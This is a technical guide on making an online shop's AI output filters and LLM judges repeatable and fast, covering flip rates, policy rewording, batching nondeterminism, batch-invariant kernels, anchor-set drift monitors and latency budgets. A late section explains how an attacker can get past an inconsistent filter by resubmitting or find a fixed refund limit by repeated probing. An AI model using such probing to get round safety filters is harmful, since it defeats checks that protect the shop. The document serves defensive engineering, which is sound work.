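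| Filter | Flip rate, requests | Flip rate, emails | Median time, requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.0% | 0% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.5% | 4.0% | 4.6 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 5.2% | 3.9 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.8% | 3.3% | 11.1 s |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.8% | 3.5% | 8.7 s |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.6% | 1.5% | 23.9 s |
| Llama Guard 3 | not tested | 0% | not timed |

At a flip rate of 5%, a second run would change the decision on 47 of the 940 large refunds that the shop's judge scores each day. The rate depends on the task as well as the model. GLM-5.1 was the least stable filter on requests and the most stable LLM judge on emails. It was also the slowest, so waiting longer for a decision did not ensure consistency. Ayyagari found an even wider spread among judges on one cloud platform at temperature 0, from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one benchmark.

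Jev's flip rate is low even though its severity score for requests changed on 75% of the repeated queries, because few of those changes affected the decision. The same model could flip more often with a threshold in a range where many outputs score. The shop should therefore measure the flip rate again after moving a threshold.

A measured rate of zero also needs an interval. Llama Guard 3 never changed its decision in 400 comparisons, and the bootstrap interval for that result is 0% to 0%, because resampling zeros can only give zeros. The "rule of three" gives a better upper limit by dividing three by the number of independent items. With 200 emails, the true share of emails on which two reruns would produce a flip could be as high as 1.5%, which would be 15,000 of the shop's million daily outputs.

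### Rewording the policy

Editing an LLM judge's policy only to make it clearer may change the judge's decisions. Weng and colleagues tested this on judges that read a record of an agent's actions and label it safe or unsafe, a task closer to output filtering than checking requests is. They rewrote the policy in three ways: rearranging sentences, substituting synonyms, and moving exceptions from individual clauses to a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the same force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default decision and level of acceptable risk.

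Some verdicts would have changed anyway, so Weng and colleagues subtract the flip rate on identical reruns:

$$\text{excess flips} = \text{flips after rewording} - \text{flips on identical reruns}$$

All the judges ran at temperature 0. Figures in the last two columns are percentage points above the rate on identical reruns.

| Judge | Flip rate on identical reruns | Excess, average of the three rewrites | Excess, exceptions moved |
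|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 | −0.8 |

GPT-5.4 mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each kind of rewrite, but most of that is rerun noise, so the rate before subtraction greatly overstates its sensitivity to wording. Its average excess could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the test, showed no excess but flipped its verdicts on 6.3% of identical reruns, so a judge can be insensitive to wording without being repeatable. The figures for Gemini leave out unreadable responses. Counting every unreadable response after a rewrite as a flip raises its average excess from 7.6 to 26.6 points.

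A flip can correct an error. In one case, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request, but the judge labelled the record unsafe in every run. After an irrelevant exception was moved to the front of the policy, the judge correctly labelled the record safe.

When Weng and colleagues deliberately loosened the policy, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Of the 516 changes, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as intended. Counting changes in each direction separately is therefore a useful check on an intended policy change, though it can't prove that the verdicts changed for the right reason. If a loosened policy produces many new refusals, something has probably gone wrong. Adding version numbers and notes about review committees to the policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe, although the rules were the same. The shop should keep that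 information in its decision records and out of the text the judge reads.

A judge's result on one policy may not apply to another. GPT-5.4 mini had the smallest excess of the four smaller judges on the first policy and the largest on a second. The shop therefore has to test its own policy and retest it after any edit, even a change of layout.

### Several outputs in one prompt

Putting many replies in one prompt saves money because the judge reads the policy only once. If the policy is 2,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process) and each reply is 100, checking 25 replies takes 52,500 tokens separately and 4,500 together. But in a shared prompt, the judge also reads the other replies and its own earlier verdicts before deciding on each reply.

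Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured how often a model's decisions change when the same items are grouped differently. They gave five open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters the same 2,000 items in random groups of 25, then regrouped the items and ran each model again. Regrouping changed 11% to 22% of decisions on two tasks, detecting harmful social media comments and marking short answers. That was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than trivial changes did, such as renaming the item labels. With four models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, 6% to 15% of decisions changed. On the easier task of rating reviews, regrouping changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of the five smaller models' decisions.

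A standard accuracy test would have missed this. Xie and Alanwar used AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Judging items in groups instead of alone moved it by between −0.033 and +0.010. Their analysis explains how such a small effect on scores can have a large effect on decisions. When the threshold is at the median score and the scores follow a bell curve, the flip rate between two groupings is

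$$F = \frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi}$$

where *D* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the grouping. If *D* is 1%, *F* is 4.5%, and if *D* is 10%, *F* is 14.4%. Flips grow roughly with the square root of *D*, so reducing the grouping's share of the variation to a tenth removes only about two thirds of them. A filter that flags few outputs has its threshold far from the median, so a smaller share of all its decisions would flip.

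Judging each group in nine orders and taking a majority vote still left 52% to 60% of the flips, partly because the same items still shared a prompt. Even a majority vote over 15 random groupings disagreed with single-item judging on 8.4% to 17.8% of decisions.

The shop should therefore give its judge one output per call, at least for refunds and borderline replies, so that no reply can affect the decision on another. To avoid most of the extra processing, Xie and Alanwar recommend caching the shared start of the prompt, which lets the model process the policy once and reuse the result. In the example above, the model would still process only 4,500 tokens from scratch. Unlike storing whole answers, this does not hide flips, because the judge makes a fresh decision each time.

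### Model changes behind the same name

A company that rents its judge over the internet may also get a different model without asking for one. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 rented model services over more than four months. Each check requested a single token, and the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens were compared over time. The 37 suspected changes affected 29 of the services and seven of the ten providers. All but three involved models with published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. Two providers declined to give details, although one of them said it makes changes regularly. The checks cannot show how many of these changes would alter a filter's decisions.

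An announced update can raise or lower a model's agreement with human judgement, so a newer version is not necessarily a safe replacement, even within the same family. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions on marking essays, and no update passed a test for equivalence with the version before it. Agreement with human markers rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell with 4.6.

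Many providers offer both a general model name, which they can point at a new version, and a dated name for one particular version. The shop should use the dated name, a practice called pinning, and save the version that the provider reports alongside each decision. Pinning prevents an automatic move to the next version, but Ayyagari's results show that it does not stop flips on identical reruns. The provider can also still change the software and hardware that run the model, or remove the pinned version, as happened during Ayyagari's study to one version due to be tested. A team that runs published weights on its own machines avoids these changes and removals by the provider, but has to maintain the machines.

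### Anchor sets

A team can detect unannounced changes by repeatedly sending the judge a fixed set of cases that people have labelled in advance. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) calls this an anchor set. Customers' requests may change, but the anchors and their labels stay the same, so a lasting change in the judge's scores on them has to come from the judge or the system running it.

Li's monitor sends one randomly chosen anchor to the judge after every few ordinary items. It then updates a running total, which works like the winnings of a gambler who bets that the judge has become more lenient:

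$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 + \lambda_i\,(g_i - g_0)\right)$$

Here *g*ᵢ is the gap between the judge's score and the human score on the latest anchor, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *g*₀ is the average gap at the start. The size of the bet, λᵢ, depends only on earlier results. If *g*₀ is 0.5, the new gap is 0.6 and the bet is 1, the total grows by 10%. Starting from 1, it would pass 100 after 49 such results in a row. A second total tracks bets that the judge has become harsher.

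If the judge has not changed, each bet breaks even on average, and the probability that any given total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Li's judge gave five scores per item, which makes ten totals, so the probability that any of them raises a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitor runs. An ordinary significance test repeated after every result does not have this guarantee, and on the same data it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

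To test the monitor, Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through each of 60 simulated runs. With 200 anchors and one anchor call for every five ordinary items, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one call for every 20 items, it detected the switch in only four. On a second dataset, the monitor with the larger anchor set detected the switch in 50 of 60 runs. Average scores in the first dataset moved by less than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the two models gave identical scores to only 63% to 83% of items, depending on what they were scoring. Li's judges rated quality, not safety, and a minor update to one model could be harder to detect than a switch between two models.

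If the shop ran one anchor for every five large refunds, it would make 188 extra judge calls a day. The typical delay in Li's first dataset was about 500 items, or roughly half a day of large refunds. Running anchors at the same rate for all replies would cost far more, so the shop might run them once an hour for replies and accept slower detection.

### Setting a tolerance

The shop can run the whole anchor set on the old and new versions before it releases a change of its own, such as a new model, an edited policy, a moved threshold or an update to the software that runs the judge. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, uses the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions. Somebody should read the cases that differ, because the new version may have either introduced an error or corrected one.

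The shop has to set a limit on differences in advance, based on the flip rate when nothing changes. Suppose the old version has a flip rate of 4% on 200 anchors. Comparing one run of the old version with one run of an equally consistent new version would give about eight differences even if the update had no effect. The probability of 14 or more by chance is about 3%, so it is reasonable to hold the release if there are 14 or more.

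With only 200 anchors, that limit misses many real changes. If the update raised the share of differing decisions from 4% to 7%, an average of 14 decisions would differ, and the test would hold the release only about half the time. With 1,000 anchors and a limit of 52, the false-alarm rate would be about the same, but the test would catch this change about 99% of the time.

A total limit also counts all flips equally, so the shop needs a stricter one for dangerous cases. It could hold back any release that allows a large refund that the old version refused and staff have labelled as fraudulent, even if few decisions change overall. Weng and colleagues set 5 percentage points of excess flips as their threshold for practical importance. On 940 large refunds a day, that would be 47 extra changed decisions, probably too many for payments the shop can't recover.

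The anchors remain useful only if developers don't adjust the filter to pass them. Li therefore kept them out of the data used to set up the rest of the monitor. When the shop changes its refund policy, staff have to relabel the affected anchors, or the test will count decisions that follow the new policy as errors.

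## Removing the causes of inconsistent decisions, and the cost

When a filter gives different decisions on the same output, the usual causes are random sampling, arithmetic that changes with the load on the machine, and text that looks the same but reaches the filter in different forms. Some remedies don't reduce the machine's throughput, while others can halve it.

### Random sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, converts the scores to probabilities, and uses them to draw a token at random. If an LLM judge gives "refuse" a probability of 80% and "allow" 20% at temperature 1, it allows the output one time in five. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 94% and 6%, and at temperature 0 the judge always chooses "refuse".

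Setting the temperature to 0 costs nothing where the provider offers it. An alternative is to fix the random numbers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how to do this in SGLang, a program for running language models on a server. The customer sends a number called a seed with each request, and the same request with the same seed gets the same draw at any temperature. For a filter, this is worse than temperature 0, because an unlucky seed would make the judge allow the 80% case every time.

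Temperature 0 is not enough by itself, because many judges still contradict themselves at that setting.

### Sums that change with the load

Computers store most of the numbers in a model in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits. They round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article the AI company published in September 2025, shows this with three numbers:

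$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0$$

$$0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first sum, the computer drops the 0.1 because it has no digits left to store it next to such a large number. In the second, the large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added. In another test, adding the same eight numbers in shuffled orders produced 102 different totals.

Rounding makes a model inconsistent only when the order of the additions changes. When the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result was identical. The order changes because a server processes several requests together, in a batch, and chooses the fastest way to divide up the sums for each batch size. With few requests, it may split one long sum between several parts of the processor and then add the partial totals. With many requests, each part can do whole sums by itself. The judge's check of the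 same refund can therefore involve different additions at quiet and busy hours. If the shop rents its judge, the batch size depends on other customers' traffic.

The resulting differences are tiny, so they change a model's choice only when two options are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a model with half a billion parameters on the same text both alone and in batches of 32. The top-ranked token differed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 1,405 steps where the raw scores of the top two tokens differed by less than 0.05. Rerunning the text alone changed none of the top-ranked tokens.

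One changed token can alter everything the model writes after it. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model for 1,000 tokens about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". An LLM judge that reasons at length can diverge at many such points, although a change of wording often leaves the verdict the same.

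Changes in the batch also affect filters that return a score. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary when the other requests in the batch change. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. The results were similar for all four models they tested. This is a reason to expect more flipped decisions at a threshold of 0.5 than at one of 0.99, but designers should still choose the threshold by weighing missed harms against false alarms.

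### The effect of batching on refusals

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether batching changes a model's own refusals. The study ran prompts at temperature 0 in batches of different sizes and used a program to label the answers. It didn't test a separate filter, so the rates may not apply to one, but the numerical cause is the same.

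With three small models, the labels changed on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary test questions, which suggested that batching affects refusals more than other answers. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be genuine. In most of the others, the labelling program had misread a refusal that was worded differently. Correcting for this reduced the rate on safety prompts to about 0.16%, though the correction relies on a single reviewer.

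An extension to 15 models did not confirm the first result either. Labels changed about equally often on safety prompts and ordinary questions (a ratio of 0.94), and the rate for safety prompts ranged from zero to 2.39% depending on the model. More labels changed from compliance to refusal (159) than from refusal to compliance (81). Models whose text changed more under batching also tended to have more changes in refusals (a correlation of 0.909), so a team could screen models by comparing their raw text at different batch sizes before labeling anything. A program also assigned the labels in the extension, so these rates may be too high as well.

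In a final test, Kadadekar took 55 cases whose labels had changed earlier and ran them again with and without batch-invariant software, which keeps the order of additions the same at every batch size. With the standard software, 22 labels changed, while with the batch-invariant software none did and the text was identical too. This is good evidence that the order of additions caused those changes, at least with that software and graphics processor. The test can't show how often labels change in ordinary traffic, because Kadadekar chose only cases that had changed before.

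### Text that only looks the same

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The two look the same to a customer, but a text pattern may match only one of them, and a model receives different tokens for each. Unusual spaces, invisible characters, different line endings, and changes in the order of the fields in a tool call cause the same problem.

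The remedy is to normalise the text, which means converting it to one standard form before the filter checks it. This adds almost no delay, but the shop then has to send the customer the normalised text, because the filter didn't check the original. For a refund, the payment program should likewise use the normalised arguments. The shop should also choose a mild form of normalisation. Unicode's "compatibility" form turns 10² into 102, while its "canonical" form merges the two versions of "é" and keeps the exponent.

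The prompt around the output also needs to stay the same. If the software adds the time or a request number to each prompt, an LLM judge never receives the same input twice, even when it checks the same output.

### Fixed rules and single scores

A fixed rule involves no sampling and usually no long floating-point sums, whose results can change with the order of addition. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, therefore recommend checking whether ordinary rules are enough before giving a step to a language model. However, fixed rules cover fewer cases than a model does.

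Even a rule can give inconsistent decisions if it handles money as floating-point numbers. Suppose a customer has had refunds of £0.10, £0.20 and £0.30 on a £0.60 order, and a rule checks that the total does not exceed the price. In most programming languages, adding the refunds in that order gives 0.6000000000000001, which fails the check. Adding them in the reverse order gives 0.6, which passes. The decision would depend on the order in which the database returned the refunds. Counting in whole pence avoids the problem.

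Where the shop needs a model, it can use a single score instead of a written verdict. The model reads the output once, and the software compares the probability of "refuse" with a threshold. This involves no random sampling, and batching can affect only one number instead of hundreds of tokens. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a small model write answers to maths questions, running each question alone and then in a batch. The answers averaged 119 tokens, and 53.8% of them differed somewhere between the two runs.

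A single score is also easier to make fully repeatable. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, point out that a model can read its input repeatably if the server stops mixing different requests arbitrarily at that stage. Only the tokens it writes afterwards need further checks, and a filter that returns one score writes almost nothing. However, the model can't reason before it decides, which may matter on hard cases. Some providers also don't give customers the probabilities.

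The shop could even avoid batching. Gond and colleagues warn that this severely reduces a server's output, which is true for a busy service that generates text, but the shop's judge scores only 940 large refunds a day. If the judge runs on the shop's own machine and takes 4 seconds per refund, that is about an hour of work. A guard model that takes 29 milliseconds per reply would need about eight hours a day to check 980,000 replies one at a time. One machine could keep up on average but would reach capacity at three times the average traffic, so the shop would need a few machines for busy periods.

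### Batch-invariant kernels

A service that has to use batches can instead use kernels that add each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a graphics processor. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote three kinds of kernel to work this way.

The hardest operation to make batch-invariant was attention, which relates each token to the ones before it. Standard kernels split the earlier text into equal pieces, and the number of pieces depends on how much of the processor is free. They might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 in one batch and two of 500 in another. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

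Caching the shared start of a prompt saves the judge from reprocessing the policy, but it can also change the order of additions if the kernel handles cached text separately from new text. When LMSYS released SGLang's repeatable mode, only one of the mode's three attention kernels worked with this cache. The shop should therefore run its repeat test once with the cache empty and once with it full.

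Published figures for the slowdown range from about a third to over half, partly because some give extra time and others give lost throughput, the amount of work done per second. If a job takes a fraction *s* longer, the throughput lost is

$$\frac{s}{1+s}$$

In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, the standard version of vLLM, another program for running models, took 26 seconds, and vLLM with batch-invariant kernels took 42. That is 61.5% more time, which is equivalent to 38% less throughput. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) calls the 61.5% a throughput cost, which overstates the loss. The table gives the main results as both added time and lost throughput.

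| Test | Extra time | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, first version of the kernels | 112% | 53% |
| vLLM, with a faster attention kernel | 62% | 38% |
| SGLang, average of six tests | 34% | 26% |
| SGLang, eight other workloads | 32% to 56% | 24% to 36% |
| SGLang, one request in 11 needing repeatable results | 124% | 55% |

The vLLM figures come from Thinking Machines Lab, the SGLang average from LMSYS, and the last two rows from Gond and colleagues. In the same units, the ordinary SGLang results roughly agree. The last row is higher because SGLang's repeatable mode applies to the whole batch. When one of 11 requests needed it, the other 10 slowed down too, and total throughput fell from 931 to about 415 tokens a second.

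Delays can grow more than you would expect from throughput, because requests start to queue. At 12 requests a second, Gond and colleagues measured a 99th-percentile delay of 28 seconds in the repeatable mode and 13.2 seconds in the standard one. At 18 requests a second, the figures were 71.1 and 17.4 seconds. All these tests measured models writing text, so the slowdown for a filter that returns one score could be quite different.

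Batch-invariant kernels keep results the same only on the same hardware and software. A new graphics processor or a software update can change the order of additions, so either one counts as a new version of the filter.

### Checking and repairing the text afterwards

LLM-42 makes results repeatable without replacing most of the kernels. The model first writes a group of tokens at full speed, in whatever batch is convenient. The system then runs the same tokens through the model again, all at once and always in a group of the same size, which fixes the order of additions. It releases only text that agrees with this second run.

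Suppose a judge writes "The refund exceeds the order price", and the second run picks "item" instead of "order". LLM-42 keeps "The refund exceeds the", replaces "order price" with "item", and lets the model continue from there. It also replaces the model's stored calculations with those from the second run, since the old ones could affect later tokens.

Checking is more efficient per token in large groups, but each mismatch wastes more work. The model had to rewrite about 7% of its tokens with groups of 32 tokens, compared with 46% with groups of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks small groups from several requests together.

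Its main advantage is that it does extra work only for the requests that need repeatable results. In the test where one request in 11 needed them, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, only about 2% below the standard mode. Even when every request needed repeatable results, it was faster than SGLang's repeatable mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. LLM-42 would suit the shop if the judge shared machines with the assistant, because the judge's verdicts would be a small part of the text those machines produce. Gond and colleagues tested LLM-42 on only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

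### Making near-ties rarer

Using more digits makes rounding errors smaller, so fewer steps are close enough to flip. On one graphics processor, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 flips in 32,640 steps with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, and 45 with float16, which stores numbers more precisely. They counted none with a 32-bit format. The 32-bit format takes about twice the memory and computation, which is more practical for a small guard model than for a large judge. Even this format does not guarantee identical results, since an extremely close tie could still flip.

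Their results also show that a team measuring flips could wrongly conclude that its filter is repeatable if it tests only one text length. In one setup, more than half the steps showed some numerical difference with texts of 256 tokens, but none did with texts of 512 tokens, because at that length the software happened to add the numbers in the same order at every batch size.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried training a model to have fewer near-ties, by adding a penalty whenever the gap between the top two raw scores was smaller than a chosen margin. They set the margin at twice the largest ordinary batching effects, because batching could lower the top score while raising the second. On maths questions, there were 128 flips with this method, 35% fewer than the 197 with ordinary training on the same data.

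The penalty also reduced accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, to 33.1%. Smaller margins reduced accuracy less but removed fewer flips. The remaining flips occurred at gaps about as wide as before, so the method can't replace a check such as LLM-42's. The benefit also didn't extend to a different task. For a filter, preventing a third of the flips probably doesn't justify losing accuracy on every output.

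### Storing decisions

The shop can also make identical outputs get identical decisions by storing the first one. The software computes a hash, a short string that is in practice unique to its input, from everything that affects the decision:

$$\text{key} = H(\text{output},\ \text{context},\ \text{versions})$$

If the key is already in the store, the software returns the saved decision without calling the filter. If not, it calls the filter and saves the result. This works with any filter, including a rented judge, and a repeated output gets its decision in milliseconds.

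Reusing stored decisions works only if the key includes everything that should affect the decision. If the key left out the customer's earlier refunds, the software could allow the day's fiftieth £30 refund by reusing its decision on the first, which would break the principle of complete mediation. Adding the refund history to the key fixes this, but adding the current time would make every key new, so no stored decision would be reused. Two copies of an output that arrive together can also get different decisions if neither finds one in the store, so the software should save only one decision per key and return it for both. It should not save timeouts or unreadable answers, because the output would then still be refused after a brief fault had ended.

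Storing decisions also preserves mistakes. If the judge allows a fraudulent reply that it would have refused nine times out of ten, every later copy of that reply gets through. When staff overturn a decision, the shop should replace the stored one. It could also make stored decisions expire, though the judge may then decide differently.

The benefit depends on how often outputs repeat exactly. A stock reply about opening hours may recur thousands of times, while a large refund rarely recurs except when the agent retries it. Changing one character produces a new key, so the store can't stop someone from rewording a blocked message to get a fresh decision.

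### What a review band changes

The shop's review band for large refunds, from 0.2 to 0.9, turns flips between "allow" and "refuse" into flips in or out of review. To do so, it has to be wider than the noise. Suppose a judge's score is the probability it gives "refuse" rather than "allow". If *g* is the gap between the raw scores of the two words, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

A score of 0.2 corresponds to a gap of −1.39 and a score of 0.9 to a gap of 2.20, so the gap would have to move by 3.58 to cross the whole band. In the bfloat16 test, 99.9% of the shifts that batching caused were no larger than 0.375, about a tenth of that distance. But the test used a very small model and a single step. A judge that reasons before scoring could reason differently from one run to the next and reach a very different score, so the shop should measure how much its own judge's scores vary.

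Decisions can still flip at the edges of the band, 0.2 and 0.9. A shift of 0.375 moves a score of 0.2 to anywhere between 0.15 and 0.27, so the same refund could go through unchecked on one run and to staff on the next. The band may even produce more flips in total than a single threshold. Suppose four refunds a day score close enough to 0.5 to land on either side with equal chance, while 30 are that close to 0.2 and two that close to 0.9. Between two runs, a single threshold at 0.5 would produce about two flips between "allow" and "refuse". The band would produce about 16, but each would move a refund into or out of review.

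Widening the band or rounding the scores only moves the edges. For example, 0.449 rounds to 0.4 but 0.451 rounds to 0.5. The shop can reduce the harm by putting the lower edge at a score where fraud is rare, so that it matters less whether a refund near that edge gets a review.

### Whether a filter should be repeatable

Inconsistency helps anyone who can keep trying. If a borderline output passes on 5% of independent tries, the probability that at least one of 20 tries succeeds is

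$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

A repeatable filter would either always allow that exact output or always block it. If the shop stored and reused the first decision, the chance of success would stay at 5% however often someone resubmitted the message. But an attacker can reword the message, and each new wording gets a new decision. Limiting attempts helps against both resubmission and rewording. With three tries instead of 20, the chance of success falls to 14%, even with an inconsistent filter.

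The main objection to repeatability is that an attacker can find a fixed limit by testing it. If a filter refuses refunds above some secret limit between £0 and £1,024, ten tries will find the limit to the nearest pound, because each try halves the range. However, random errors offer little protection. If the filter gives its usual answer 95% of the time, the attacker can try each amount three times and take the majority answer. That takes 30 tries and has about a 93% chance of finding the limit.

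A consistent mistake is also easier to share. If a filter always allows a certain fraudulent message and 1,000 people copy it, all 1,000 succeed. If the filter allows the message only 5% of the time, about 50 succeed on their first try. Once the shop corrects a consistent mistake, though, it can test the message again to confirm that the correction works. An inconsistent filter might refuse the message on that test by chance.

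*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues for variability in language models generally, on the grounds that a model represents a range of possible answers and forcing it to give only one hides what else it might do. According to the paper, rare but dangerous answers may appear only when testers sample many times, so a single repeatable run underestimates the risk. It adds that once someone finds an exploit, it works reliably on a deterministic model. The paper recommends aiming for a stable range of answers and stable meaning rather than identical text.

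This argument is mostly about models that generate answers, and it supports testing them many times. The shop should sample its assistant repeatedly to find harmful replies it can write, then run those replies through the filter. It doesn't follow that the filter's decisions should vary. Repeatable decisions, with or without identical scores, are close to what Joshi and colleagues call semantic stability.

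Mandl and colleagues make the same distinction. In their approach, a model's work may vary from run to run, but the check that accepts or rejects the result stays fixed, and the model can't change it. They describe three hypothetical runs in which an agent changes a payment program to validate bank account numbers. Two runs produce different code that meets all the conditions, so the check accepts both. The third uses an unapproved software library, so the check rejects it. The conditions cover only what the people who wrote them thought of. If none of them mentions account numbers in lower case, the check could accept two programs that treat those numbers differently.

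If the shop wants some unpredictability, it can use it to add checks. For example, staff could review a random 5% of the 800 large refunds that the judge allows each day before the shop pays them. That would be 40 refunds and two hours of work a day. An attacker who had learned which refunds the judge allows still could not be sure of avoiding human review, and the random selection would never approve a refund that the judge had not allowed.

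## Setting a time budget and keeping the filter within it

Some measures that make a filter repeatable also slow it down, so a team has to know how much delay it can accept. The shop's starting budgets were 100 milliseconds for a reply, 300 for a reversible action and 5 seconds for a high-risk one, all at the 99th percentile. Whether a filter can meet them depends on how long each check takes, how the checks are arranged and how busy the machines are.

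### Budgeting for slow requests

*Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a prompt filter that turns text into a list of numbers and passes the list to a small classifier. In one version, the median delay was 41 milliseconds and the mean was 53, but the 99th percentile was 326. The two components took only 38 milliseconds in total when timed separately, so a team that relied on that sum would have underestimated the 99th percentile by a factor of more than eight.

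Slow requests also affect a larger share of people than of requests, because most people make several requests. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being late, a customer who receives ten replies has a 9.6% chance of at least one late one. An agent that makes 50 tool calls for a task has a 39% chance.

Some companies use a looser percentile. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter on the inputs and outputs of Uber's customer-facing agents, with a target of under 100 milliseconds at the 90th percentile. For the shop, a 90th-percentile target would allow 98,000 late replies a day, compared with 9,800 at the 99th. Targets for filters on the user's prompt can be shorter. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) gives under 50 milliseconds as typical.

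A sensible budget also depends on how long the user or agent is already waiting. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, tested PolicyGuard-4B, a 4-billion-parameter guard model that checks a web-browsing agent's actions against a written policy. The guard model took 26.8 milliseconds per call on average, while the agent took 2.86 seconds per action. Over ten actions, the filter added 0.27 seconds to the agent's roughly 29 seconds. The same check would use more than a quarter of the shop's budget for a reply.

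Blocking an action can add more delay than checking it. When PolicyGuard-4B blocks an action, the agent has to propose another, which takes about 2.86 seconds. If the filter blocked one action in ten and every retry passed, retries would add an average of 0.29 seconds per action, more than ten times as long as the checks take. Reducing false alarms can therefore save more time than using a faster filter model.

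### Checks in sequence and in parallel

Suppose the shop checks each reply with a 1-millisecond rule, a 30-millisecond guard model and a 60-millisecond privacy check. The checks take 91 milliseconds in sequence but only 60 in parallel, because the reply then waits only for the slowest one. A refusal from any check can end the wait early, but this rarely saves time because nearly all replies are allowed, and an allowed reply needs all three results.

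Running checks in parallel increases the chance that at least one is late. If each of *n* checks is late with probability *q*, independently of the others, the share of late requests is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If five checks are each late 1% of the time, independently of one another, 4.9% of requests are late. To keep the total at 1%, each check can be late only about 0.2% of the time. If all five run on one machine and slow down together, the total could be closer to 1%, but sharing the machine may make each check slower.

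When checks run in sequence, their average delays add up, but their 99th percentiles (p99s) don't. Suppose two checks each take 20 milliseconds 99% of the time and 200 milliseconds otherwise, so each has a p99 of 20 milliseconds. If their delays are independent, about 2% of requests have at least one slow check, and the p99 of the sequence is 220 milliseconds rather than 40.

A safer method is to divide both the time budget and the permitted share of late requests among the checks. If five checks in sequence each get 20 milliseconds and each exceeds that on at most 0.2% of requests, at most 1% of requests can exceed 100 milliseconds. This holds even if the delays are correlated.

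Parallel checks use more computation, because the guard model runs even on outputs that a rule would have refused. The shop could run its rule first, then the two models in parallel. This takes 61 milliseconds, only one more than running all three at once, and avoids both model calls whenever the rule refuses an output.

NVIDIA reports that the first layer of checks in its guardrails toolkit added about half a second on average, and that further layers added little more delay. Detection of policy violations rose from 75% to 83% with the first layer and towards 99% with the others. These are the company's own figures for its own product, but they are a reason to measure the total delay with all the checks running instead of multiplying the delay of one check by the number of checks.

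### Waiting for a free machine

An output may also have to wait while the filter deals with earlier ones. If a check needs *S* milliseconds of processing and its machine is busy for a fraction *ρ* of the time, the simplest formula for the average delay, including the wait, is

$$T=\frac{S}{1-\rho}$$

A 30-millisecond check takes 60 milliseconds on average when the machine is busy half the time, and 300 milliseconds when it is busy 90% of the time. Raising the load from 50% to 90% gets 1.8 times as much work out of the machine, but requests take five times as long on average.

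The shop's 980,000 replies a day average 11.3 a second. If the filter takes 30 milliseconds to check each one, one machine would be busy 34% of the time and the average delay would be 45 milliseconds. At two and a half times that traffic, it would be busy 85% of the time and the delay would be about 200 milliseconds. A second machine taking half the replies would reduce the delay at that peak to 52 milliseconds. The shop therefore has to buy enough capacity for its busiest hour, even if the machines are mostly idle at night.

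The formula applies when requests arrive at random, the machine handles one at a time, and processing times vary widely. The p99 is then about 4.6 times the average, or 1.4 seconds at 90% load. If every check took exactly 30 milliseconds, the average delay at 90% load would be 165 milliseconds instead of 300. A guard model's average delay probably falls between the two, because its processing time varies with the length of the text.

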